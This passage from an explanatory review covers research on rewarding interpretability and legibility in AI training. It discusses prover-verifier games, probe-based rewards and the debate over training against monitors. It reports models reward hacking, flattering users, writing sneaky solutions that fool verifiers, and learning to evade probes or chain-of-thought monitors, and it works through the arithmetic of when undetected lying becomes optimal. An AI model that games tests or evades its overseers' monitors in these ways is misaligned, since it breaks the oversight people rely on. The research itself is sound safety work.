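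Yet the reasoning that helps student models may not be what people find clearest, or what the best models produce. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) notes that leading models' reasoning is meandering and verbose, even though their final answers have improved. The study of weak-to-strong legibility examined 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models and found that the leading open models did relatively poorly on measures of efficiency or usefulness to weaker models. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites findings that small students learn better from short solutions and do not always gain from the strongest teacher. These results suggest that a company could profit from training a teacher to write clearly for its students, but they do not show that interpretable internals would bring the same benefit.

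The compute saved on students would also have to offset the extra compute needed to make the teacher interpretable. Suppose training a teacher normally takes 100 units of compute and training each student takes 5, and an interpretable teacher would reduce the compute for each student by 20 per cent, or 1 unit. If interpretability adds 10 per cent to the teacher's compute, the company would have to train ten students to offset it. If the teacher needs eight times as much compute, as the language model with sparse bottlenecks did, the company would have to train 700.

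Steerling-8B is the best evidence that the penalty for interpretability can be small. Madsen and colleagues trained language models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of compute, and found a small penalty that did not grow with scale. The concept layer makes up 4 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter model. On average, Steerling-8B's benchmark results were within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized models trained on roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. But this is Guide Labs' own assessment, and the other models also differed in their data and training. The developers also had to label over a trillion tokens of text with concepts from a library of more than 33,000, work that the compute comparison leaves out. Because they used concept labels and a special architecture rather than human comparisons, the result measures the penalty for one kind of interpretability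 and does not test the altered RLHF objective.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* also gives some reason to doubt that a trade-off is inevitable. Across its six image models, interpretability did not correlate with performance on any benchmark examined. But six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and none was trained on human ratings of interpretability.

The advocate of interpretable teachers also argued that simple, modular internals would be easier for gradient descent to improve, much as well-organised software is easier for programmers to change. But the advocate conceded that what is easy for gradient descent to work with may be very different from what is easy for people to understand. The commenter who proposed periodic human checks suggested that governments could ban or heavily tax the alternatives. Interpretable models would then not need a commercial advantage,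 but the rules would have to cover all the main competitors.

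## Reinforcement learning experiments on language models

No experiment appears to have used reinforcement learning to make a language model's internals easier for people to understand. Several have rewarded something similar that is easier to score. Most score text, such as a solution that a reader can check or an explanation that lets a reader predict the model's behavior. Others base the reward on activations, which is closer to the altered RLHF objective. But these rewards concern the truth of a claim or the tone of an answer, and a model can do well on either without its computation becoming easier to follow.

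### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Training a model only to get the right answer can make its written solutions hard to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI showed this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* by training a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose, but the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. People given 45 seconds to judge a solution were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with the original model's.

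The researchers' remedy was a game between two models. A prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier estimates whether each one is correct. The prompt gives the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier, which gives the verifier realistic mistakes to learn from. Each round has two steps:

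1. Train a verifier on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss of an ordinary reward model, plus a term that keeps the scores centred on zero.
2. Train a prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning, with a small KL penalty.

Both models start each round from their original weights, so only the verifier's training data change from one round to the next. To calculate the reward, the software takes the verifier's score for a solution and subtracts the average score for the batch of solutions to the same problem. Calling the result V′, the reward is

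$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the helpful prover writes two correct solutions, with V′ of 3 and −1, and two wrong ones, with V′ of 1 and −3. The first correct solution earns 3, and the other three earn −1 each. A correct solution that fails to convince the verifier therefore earns no more than a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritised correctness, but training went worse. They suspected that the two roles had quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the mistakes.

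They analysed an idealised version of the game, in which a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. They proved that if the verifier commits to its strategy first, then at equilibrium the helpful prover is always correct and always accepted, and no prover can get a wrong solution accepted. Real language models do not meet the conditions of the proof, so the method needed testing on people.

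In the main test, 75 contractors judged equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions under the same 45-second limit. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often, though still less often than those of the model rewarded only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of correctness a legibility tax. They thought the unavoidable loss might be smaller, because their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. A second model could turn the first one's rough work into a readable proof.

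The results also bear on using AI raters in place of people. Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover performed well but its solutions were hard to read. The researchers could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause of these problems, but they suspected that a very weak verifier cannot check the work at all and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

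One variant dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, as standard RLHF does with a reward model. The researchers let each round run until fewer than 20 per cent of the prover's answers to training problems were correct, then added its solutions to the next verifier's training data. The prover generally took longer to fool later verifiers. A pilot test with ten people found no significant improvement in how well they judged the solutions, but the participants saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue may have distorted the result.

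The prover-verifier game rewards legible output, which, as Kirchner and colleagues note, is different from an interpretable model. A reader can check a legible solution without knowing how the model found it. For example, a model could recall an answer from its training data, then write out a clean derivation and earn the full reward.

### Explanations that predict what the model does

An explanation can also describe the model instead of the problem. *Self-CTRL*, the method that scores explanations by how well an outside simulator can use them, asks the model two questions separately. One asks for a concrete response y, and the other asks how the model handles requests of that kind, which produces an explanation m. A function φ(m, y) gives a high score when the explanation predicts the response. Training maximises the average of φ, and its gradient is

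$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\phi(m, y)\,\big(\nabla \log p(y) + \nabla \log p(m)\big)\big]$$

The first term in the inner brackets changes the model's behaviour to fit its explanations, and the second changes its explanations to fit its behaviour. A developer can use either term alone.

In the clearest test, the researchers trained a model to write out flips for 100 invented coins, each with a name and its own probability of landing heads. For 50 of the coins, they also trained it to state the probability. For another 40, they then rewarded it for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips. If the model writes seven heads and three tails, stating 0.7 scores 7 log 0.7 + 3 log 0.3, or about −6.1, while stating 0.5 scores −6.9.

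They measured success by R², which is 1 when the stated probabilities match the model's flips exactly and 0 when they are no better than stating the average every time. On the 40 coins, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On ten other coins, for which the model never received a reward or a stated probability, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had directly learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins scored 0.62 on those ten.

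A second experiment rewarded rules that describe when a model refuses requests. A jury of language models judged whether responses followed the rules, since no formula can determine this for rules written in English. Training the explanations improved an outside model's predictions of refusals from 36 to 92 per cent. Training the behaviour instead reduced failures on a test of harmful requests from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent, without substantially increasing refusals of harmless ones. Like ExpO and tree regularisation, behaviour training can succeed by simplifying the relation between inputs and outputs, in this case by making the model follow a rule that fits in a few sentences.

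In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) applied a similar reward to chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. The cues used in training changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 35 per cent of general-knowledge questions. A second model, the simulator, read the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer, and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. Reasoning counted as faithful if the prediction was right. The reasoning therefore had to attribute the answer to the cue when the cue had changed it, but not otherwise.

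In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. The model answered no both before and after training, but would have answered yes without the user's opinion. Before training, its reasoning did not mention the opinion. Afterwards, it wrote in its reasoning that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to the user's view. The flattery remained because the model was rewarded only for being honest about its reasons. Removing the flattery would require another reward, but a developer would at least know it was there.

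Hase and Potts measured success with the geometric mean of two rates, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone:

$$G = \sqrt{\text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}$$

On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the detection rate from 12 to 87 per cent while false alarms stayed below 3 per cent. If the false alarm rate were exactly 3 per cent, G would rise from 0.34 to 0.92.

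The gains were much smaller when the changed question was not about a cue. For ordinary variations, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points. On two of the four datasets, this improvement came from more predictable answers, not better reasoning. With cues, the largest model's G rose from 34 to 72 per cent when the cues argued for an answer, but only from 53 to 57 per cent when they argued against one. Gains from training on cues did not transfer to ordinary variations, or vice versa, so a developer would probably need examples of every kind of influence that matters.

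Reinforcement learning was not the best way to use this score. In the main cue experiments, the model rewrote its own unfaithful reasoning until the simulator predicted correctly, and then trained on the rewritten version. Hase and Potts compared this with sampling eight attempts at each question and reinforcing the faithful ones:

| | Rewriting | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a G of 78 per cent | 2 hours | more than 10 hours |
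| G on kinds of cue not used in training | 81 per cent | about 67 per cent |
| Average length of reasoning (137 words before training) | 133 words | 187 words |

Both methods used the same score. The extra length suggests that reinforcement learning partly reinforced a trait that happened to accompany faithful reasoning. A reward for clear internals could also reinforce traits that happen to accompany clarity.

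All these experiments judge explanations by behaviour. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to the lack of a ground truth for faithful explanations. The study therefore trains models on "pseudo-faithful" explanations, which are only more likely to pass the behavioural test. An explanation can pass this test without explaining the computation. For example, a model can correctly state that its coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time without explaining how it produces the flips.

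### Rewards read from a model's activations

Activations can contain information that a model does not put into words, and it is possible to base a reward on it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, and used Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Their system has four probes, which work in sequence:

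1. As the model answers a question, one probe marks each phrase that makes a checkable claim.
2. Another probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If that probability is high enough, the software asks the model, in a separate context, to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
4. A third probe scores retractions, and a fourth scores corrections. Each estimates the probability that the response properly dealt with the false claim.

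To train the probes, the researchers collected the model's answers to questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted the claims, checked them by searching the web, and graded the retractions and corrections. The probes learned to reproduce its verdicts from Gemma's activations. The reward for a retraction or correction y is a product:

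$$R(y) = \text{legibility}(y) \times \text{relevance}(y) \times p_{\text{probe}}(y)$$

The original Gemma rates the first two factors by reading the text. With ratings of 0.9 and 1.0 and a probe reading of 0.8, the reward is 0.72. If the text is gibberish, the reward is close to zero regardless of the probe reading. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers also set a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions and adjusted a penalty weight during training to keep the model near that ratio. Adjusting λ to keep an interpretability score from falling below a minimum works the same way.

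During training, the software fed the model's text to a frozen copy of the original model, and the reward probes read the copy's activations rather than those of the model being trained. This left only the selection term of the two-part gradient, so the model could increase its reward only by writing different text.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent. Of every 100 hallucinations the original model would have produced, training prevented 10 by making the model more accurate. The software prevented another 35 by inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The other 13 of the 58 were false claims that the model fixed or withdrew. The 58 per cent reduction also depends on sampling 32 responses to each suspect claim and keeping the one that the probes rated best. Using the trained model without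 the probes would give only the 10 per cent reduction.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had found an easier way to raise its reward, such as making fewer claims. It averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. However, Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could have affected both. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

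They also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. When they used the probes to pick the best of 32 responses, the success rate was essentially the same with the trained model's activations as with the frozen copy's, though this comparison used only one training run. Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls the result surprising and acknowledges that simply training a model against a probe teaches the model to fool the probe.

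The evidence on the probes that look for false claims is harder to interpret. One probe marks the claims, and a second estimates whether each is false. The second had an AUC of 0.94 on validation data. On the trained model, with corrections inserted, 85 per cent of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56 per cent of the false claims. These two percentages depend on one fixed threshold and on how well the first probe marked the claims, so comparing them with the AUC doesn't show whether accuracy fell. Training never rewarded the model for changing these probes' readings, so it put less pressure on them than on the reward probes. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might eventually teach a model to evade even probes on a frozen copy. This possibility is central to the dispute over training on internal signals.

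Two results support using activations as a source of reward. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800 in computing, roughly 90 times less than the estimated $344,000 for having Gemini search the web. The probes also chose better responses than the model did when it rated its own from 1 to 10. With 256 responses to choose from, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The activations evidently carried information about response quality that the model's own ratings did not.

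### Editing what the data teach

A reward can teach a model things nobody intended. In Goodfire's example, a model trains on correct maths solutions written in the style of a pirate, and becomes both better at maths and more inclined to talk like a pirate. An interpretability tool can break the training update into features with readable labels, which shows both effects. According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate features from the update doesn't work for long, because the model learns another way to represent the style.

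In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on *Features as Rewards*, look for such side effects before training starts. They use a sparse autoencoder to convert the preferred and rejected answers in a dataset into features, then test statistically which features are more common in one group than in the other. These features suggest what a model might learn from the data. Using this method, they found that training on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, made a model easier to trick into unsafe answers.

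A developer who finds an unwanted trait can subtract it from the reward. If s(x, y) is a score for how strongly an answer expresses the trait, the new reward is

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s(x, y)$$

The score can come from a probe or an autoencoder feature, and it estimates log c, where c is a classifier's rating of how much the trait is present. Putting r′ into the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives

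$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)\; c(x, y)^{-\lambda/\beta}$$

so the subtraction divides out the extra probability that an answer gains from the trait. Suppose a cheerful answer has a reward of 1.0 and a neutral one 0.6, the reference model gives them equal probability, and β is 0.1. The best policy chooses the cheerful answer 98 per cent of the time. If the cheerfulness scores are 0.8 and 0, setting λ to 0.5 brings both rewards to 0.6, and the policy chooses each answer half the time.

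Bhalla and colleagues describe three other ways to get a similar effect. A developer can filter out the data that teach the trait. The developer can also tell the model in the training prompts to show the trait, so that it associates the trait with the instruction, and then leave the instruction out when people use the model. The third way, activation steering, works in the same way but pushes the model's activations towards the trait during training instead of using an instruction. A model that already expresses the trait learns little more of it from the data.

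To test these methods, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to show five traits, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote the responses to 5 per cent of the prompts in the instruction-following data, and made new preference pairs that favoured the trait for 5 per cent of the prompts in the next stage. This was enough to instil every trait. All four methods then reduced the traits substantially, although filtering individual tokens was less reliable for traits that affect a whole answer. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a model to pairs of answers without a separate reward model or newly sampled answers. DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF, but the test does not show how well the methods would work when a policy can search for ways around them.

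In the shaped reward r − λs, s rates a trait of the answer, not how interpretable the model is. The method makes it easier to understand the training data and what the reward encourages. A developer could use it to produce a model with exactly the intended traits and still have no idea how the model computes anything.

### Learning in a prompt instead of the weights

Most training stores what a model learns in its weights, where it is hard to read. Prompt optimisation leaves the weights alone and improves the written instructions that the model receives. Biddulph and Carroll, in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, used a method called GEPA, in which a language model repeatedly revises the instructions to increase the reward. They wanted to know whether the resulting prompts would reveal reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what the developer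 wanted. They built three environments with deliberate flaws:

- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint when there is one and answering correctly when there isn't.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users describe mistaken or speculative ideas. The reward favours agreeing with users who have followed AI advice uncritically in the past, but not with sceptical users.
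- In Word Chain, the model links words through familiar phrases and then criticises its own chain. A language model grades the result after reading the criticism, so admitting a weak link can lower the reward.

Biddulph and Carroll compared optimised prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning that hacked about as often. Prompts that caused frequent hacking described the strategy in what they call a significant majority of cases. In all three environments, the reinforcement-learning models mentioned it less consistently in their chains of thought.

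The difference was especially clear in Targeted Sycophancy. One optimised prompt told the model to check how the user had treated advice before, then either debunk the user's suspicion or confirm it as objectively true. The models trained by reinforcement learning only sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they did not believe what they were confirming, and very rarely mentioned that they treated trusting users differently. However, the researchers chose environments in which a model can hack without reasoning about it in writing, and they expected prompts to have the greatest advantage there.

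A readable strategy is also easy to edit. When a language model removed the exploitative instructions from the prompt and kept the rest, hacking generally fell and performance on the intended task improved. Sometimes innocent-looking text that remained still caused some hacking. Biddulph and Carroll thought a person could reasonably check for such text by hand, since each training run produces only one prompt.

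*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports another case in which readers could see a strategy in GEPA prompts. Agents had a designated channel for requesting information. The optimised prompts for two Qwen models contained rules for making the right decision from visible features of the task, so the agents could succeed without relying on the channel.

In two of the three flawed environments, no prompt led to as much reward as reinforcement learning did, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. Showing GEPA examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. A reader of the forum post suggested studying the remaining gap by comparing the average activations of the prompted and trained models on the same material, then using a sparse autoencoder to describe the difference.

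A prompt also records only what the optimiser had to add. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimisation, so the optimised prompt did not need an instruction to do so. Other behaviour that comes from the original weights need not appear in the prompt either, so prompt optimisation makes a new strategy readable but leaves the model itself as opaque as before.

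### What carries over to the altered RLHF objective

Several parts of the proposed design have some experimental support. A small probe trained on resource-intensive judgements can supply a reward at every step, and multiplying scores can keep a good score from making up for a very bad one. Refitting the judge each round on the newest model's mistakes made it harder to fool, at least when the judge read text. The design's central component, a score for how well people understand the model's processing, has not been tested in this way.

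A developer can scramble a trained policy's activations between two linear steps without changing its outputs. The verifier in the prover-verifier game would give the same scores as before, because it reads only the text. So would the simulators that predict behaviour and Goodfire's reward probes, which read a frozen copy. A reward for interpretability should fall when someone scrambles a readable model, but these rewards would not change.

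A reward computed from the policy's own activations would be sensitive to such changes. But a hallucination probe needs only one recoverable pattern among billions of activations, no matter how hard the rest of the computation is to interpret.

The labels also differ. Gemini could check a claim about history by searching the web, which gave Prasad and colleagues something close to correct answers for their probes. No comparable source shows whether a person has correctly understood a language model's computation. The nearest substitute would be to have people study displays of the model's internals, predict its errors or the effects of changing a component, and then compare the predictions with what happens. A developer would need enough of these results to train a reward model before an experiment of this kind could test the altered objective.

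## Arguments over whether training on a measure ruins it

Even a developer with enough such results to fit a good interpretability score would face an objection to training on it. Many AI safety researchers argue that a measurement of a model's internals stops being trustworthy once training optimises it. The developer would lose a way of checking the model, perhaps without getting a more understandable one in return. The argument has four steps:

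1. Every interpretability score is imperfect, so some networks score well even though people do not understand them.
2. Training favours any change that raises the score, whether or not it helps people understand the network.
3. Changes that raise the score without adding understanding are often easier to reach than changes that add it.
4. After training, a high score is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the same score was before, and it cannot serve as an independent check.

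Few people dispute that scores are imperfect or that training favors any change that raises them. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) calls the problem an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The dispute is mostly about whether changes that raise the score without making the model more interpretable are easier to reach than changes that do make it more interpretable, and by how much.

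Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave a well-known version of the objection in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He wrote that optimising against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect, but he didn't say how large each part is. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz (2025) turned this into an absolute rule that developers should train a model only on its output, and never on the method that produced the output or the technique they use to study that method, because that technique is how they find out that the model is misbehaving.

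OpenAI and others have found that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it, according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*.

An example by Matt MacDermott, which RohanS summarises in the forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), puts numbers on the value of an independent check. Suppose that only 10 per cent of a developer's ideas for training produce an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. If the developer tries one idea after another and discards every model that fails, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

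$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

If the developer instead adds the test to the training objective, and models can easily get around it, nearly all of them pass and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10 per cent. Using the test as a filter takes between five and six training runs, on average, to get one passing model, since only 18 per cent pass. Training on the test would be the better choice if it made more than half of the models aligned. MacDermott's example rules this out by assuming that the test is easy to get around.

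### What changes when the reward is for being understandable

Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz were writing about penalising a model when a tool detects bad thoughts. The task reward often encourages the same behaviour that such a penalty discourages. For example, a coding model that exploits a flaw in its tests gets a high task reward, and it gets the highest total reward if it also avoids detection. A reward for being understandable does not single out any behaviour, so the model may have nothing to gain by hiding.

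*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, a 2026 paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, offers a way to predict how training affects the usefulness of written reasoning for monitoring. They split the reward into one term for the output and another for the reasoning. They predicted that training would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring if the two terms conflict, leave it unchanged if they are unrelated, and improve it if they favour the same thing. In their experiments, conflicting terms did make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and were also hard to optimise. RohanS suggests that rewarding legible reasoning may be roughly unrelated to most output rewards, whereas penalising reward hacking conflicts with them.

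The same test is less reassuring when applied to a model's internals. If an understandable computation does the task as well as an opaque one, the two rewards do not conflict. But the weight-sparse language models needed far more compute than dense models of similar ability. Where opaque computation works better, the model gets the highest total reward by computing opaquely in the parts the score does not cover, so training can exploit gaps in the score's coverage.

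A score can also go wrong without any conflict. The decorative neurons in ARC's comment thread would appear because they were the easiest way to raise the score. *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to*, a short forum post, proposes weighing how easily a model can disguise the relevant features without harming its own thinking against how strongly training encourages the behaviour behind them. For an interpretability reward, the corresponding comparison is between adding decoys and reorganising the computation. A few extra neurons use almost none of a large network's capacity, while making the whole computation readable could use a great deal of it. Unless the score tests whether the readable parts perform the computation, adding decoys is the easier way to raise it.

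Training for interpretability could also improve other checks. If it really does make a network easier to understand, tools that played no part in the training should work better on it, whereas training against one lie detector gives a developer no reason to expect others to work better. The explanation-based penalty of Plumb and colleagues had this effect on a small scale, as people who had played no part in the training needed fewer steps to reach a target price. Failure would also have wider effects than a model fooling a single lie detector, because misleading internal displays undermine every test that relies on them.

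### Changing what a system wants but not what it believes

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. He thinks training them in a straightforward way on interpretability signals is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless interpretability tools become good enough to detect every problematic thought. But he argues that the human brain uses a version of this training that avoids the most direct form of the problem.

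Byrnes gives the example of compassion. A person can feel bad on learning that a friend is suffering far away, even without seeing or hearing it. Byrnes infers that something in the brain reads the person's beliefs and turns them into a reward. He argues that the beliefs stay accurate because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs when predictions turn out wrong and desires in response to rewards.

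In Byrnes's simplified picture, desires are a linear function of beliefs. If b is a list of numbers representing the beliefs involved in a plan, the plan's desirability is w·b. A simple pair of learning rules with the property he describes is

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{belief}} = -\eta\,\nabla(\text{prediction error}), \qquad \Delta w = \eta\,\big(r - w\cdot b\big)\,b$$

Here θ_belief stands for the weights that produce the beliefs, η is the learning rate, and r is the reward, which depends partly on what the interpretability system reads in b. Suppose a plan that would hurt a friend has a desirability of 0.2 and the reward is −1. The reward minus the desirability is −1.2, so w changes to make such plans less desirable. The reward does not appear in the rule for beliefs, so it creates no pressure to stop believing that the friend would be hurt.

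In a correction added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes noted that separating beliefs from desires removes the direct pressure on the beliefs but not the selection among plans. Suppose the reward depends on a deception detector, and the system already has two deceptive plans, only one of which triggers the detector. No gradient would create the undetected plan if it did not exist, but if the system happened to try it, the higher reward would make the system choose it more often. A plan that only partly avoided detection could also get a somewhat higher reward, and the system could move from there to plans that avoided it better. Byrnes still considers this setup much less obviously doomed than the language-model case, because the reward cannot rewrite the beliefs to make new plans possible. He does not claim that the human version is especially robust.

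Language models have no such division. A commenter suggested using gradient routing, which restricts a training signal to chosen weights, to apply the reward only to weights responsible for desires. The commenter acknowledged that such weights may not exist and that creating them might make the model less competitive.

### Whether an accurate probe is enough

In March 2026, a forum user called williawa made a more optimistic argument in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"*. Williawa accepts Yudkowsky's claim but considers how large each effect is. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at coding problems, and an accurate probe finds reward hacking in 16 of them. Most of the other 16 will be honest, because an accurate probe misses few hacks. Rewarding those 16 makes attempts like them more common, so reinforcement learning mainly reinforces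 honest work.

The argument depends on how hard training then optimises. Say that 16 of the 32 attempts are honest and 16 are hacks, and that the probe catches 95 per cent of hacks and never flags honest work. On average, 0.8 hacks escape, so about 95 per cent of the unflagged attempts are honest. Now suppose an undetected hack earns Δ more reward than honest work, because it passes more tests. By the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the odds of an undetected hack against honest work end up as

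$$\frac{0.8}{16}\, \exp(\Delta/\beta)$$

With Δ = 0.3 and a strong KL penalty (β = 1), undetected hacks make up about 6 per cent of the unflagged attempts at the optimum. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), they make up half. If honest work earns as much as hacking, Δ is zero and the share stays below 5 per cent at any β.

*No, detached linear probes won't save us* makes the same point about a far better probe, one that misses a lie in only 1 of 10,000 samples, arguing that reinforcement learning is good at finding rare successes and making them common. The formula gives this some support. If a missed lie earns 1 unit more reward than an honest answer and β is 0.1, the odds of the missed lie over the honest answer rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so at the optimum the model would lie undetected about twice as often as it told the truth. The formula doesn't show how long training would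 take to reach that optimum, and the post complains that the training runs in the published evidence were too short to find out.

The same probe is more dangerous when gradient descent can differentiate through it. Williawa argues that gradient descent can shift activations slightly much more easily than it can rebuild the circuits behind a complicated behaviour. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) proved that ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't create direct pressure to shift activations, because the probe changes only the size of the reward. The training gradient for the altered RLHF objective then has a selection term but no direct term. A commenter on the critical post agreed that the two set-ups fail differently, because a reward changes what the model writes and changes the internals only as a side effect.

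The experimental evidence does not settle how accurate a probe must be. RohanS describes tests of lie detectors by FAR, a safety research organisation, in which models lied less than 25 per cent of the time if the detector caught more than about 80 per cent of lies. A strong KL penalty or training on a fixed set of answers had a similar effect. In the coding experiments in *Steering RL Training*, a probe that was right only about 80 per cent of the time eliminated reward hacking in every run, though a minority of runs showed signs of the problem that critics predict.

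By contrast, a student project by Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, found that even a much better probe could fail as a reward. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on the correct answers, a probe on the model's activations recognised correct solutions with an AUC of 0.982, up from 0.912 before. But the model's performance collapsed when they added that probe to the reward. A probe's accuracy on the solutions a model normally writes is weak evidence of its accuracy on the solutions that score highest.

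In a comment, williawa ranked four set-ups from worst to best: letting gradients flow through the probe, using the probe only in the reward, having the probe read a frozen copy of the model, and Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires. This ranking is a problem for anyone who wants to reward interpretability, because only the worst set-up has a direct term, the part of the gradient that changes the internals behind a given answer. Developers who want readable internals usually need that term. Those who want honest text don't, because the model can already write it and training only has to make it more common. Byrnes's design protects the model's beliefs by keeping the reward from affecting them, which also means the reward can't make them easier to read.

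### The criticism of Goodfire

In early 2026, much of the dispute was about Goodfire, which based rewards on probes and edited training updates, both uses of interpretability tools that Mowshowitz's rule forbids. Goodfire compares training today to an astronomically expensive lottery ticket, because developers can understand the result only afterwards. It wants to use interpretability to guide training as it happens.

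Some critics of the editing method argued that when a developer breaks a training update into labelled features and removes the unwanted ones, the pressure to learn the unwanted behaviour moves into the parts that nobody has labelled or understood correctly. Goodfire's own example of a model that learned to talk like a pirate gives this some support, since removing the pirate features did not work for long.

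Others objected to the likely use of the research. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, defended this line of work in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). A commenter replied that the real concern was a company being paid to help leading AI developers train on model internals, when everyone needs interpretability tools to be kept out of training so that they can serve as a test. Nanda doubted that this was Goodfire's main plan. He also thought leading developers would be slow to adopt such methods, because changing their training software is difficult and risky. Another commenter estimated that the change would take a few days at most.

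Nanda mainly argued that all training optimises some stand-in for what developers want, such as a reward model that rates answers. He saw no fundamental reason to accept training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Bronson Schoen replied that if training on outputs goes wrong, researchers can still look at the model's written reasoning and then its internals, whereas they may have nowhere further to look if training on internals goes wrong. Schoen also expected developers to adopt any useful technique unless someone had shown that it caused harm, which he thought put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

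Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that some can keep working when others fail. For example, more complex probes may still work after simple linear ones stop working. He also questioned how much would be lost, since he did not yet trust any existing lie detector and regarded the use of interpretability in developers' safety reports as experimental. His doubts weaken both the claim that training on internals would destroy a valuable check today and the case for using the same tools as rewards.

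### Keeping some measures out of training

In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private test version of a training platform that reproduced its method of rewarding a model with probes, and critics objected again. Arike (2026) replied in *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* that no kind of measure should be ruled out in advance, as long as developers set aside other measures, uncorrelated with the ones they train on, to check the result.

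The value of a held-out measure depends on that lack of correlation. Suppose 20 per cent of the models that score well after interpretability training are full of decoys and the rest are understandable. If a held-out test passes 90 per cent of the understandable models and 10 per cent of those with decoys, the share of passing models that have decoys is 0.02/(0.72 + 0.02), or about 3 per cent. If the decoys also work on the held-out test, so that 60 per cent of the models with decoys pass, the share rises to 0.12/(0.72 + 0.12), or about 14 per cent.

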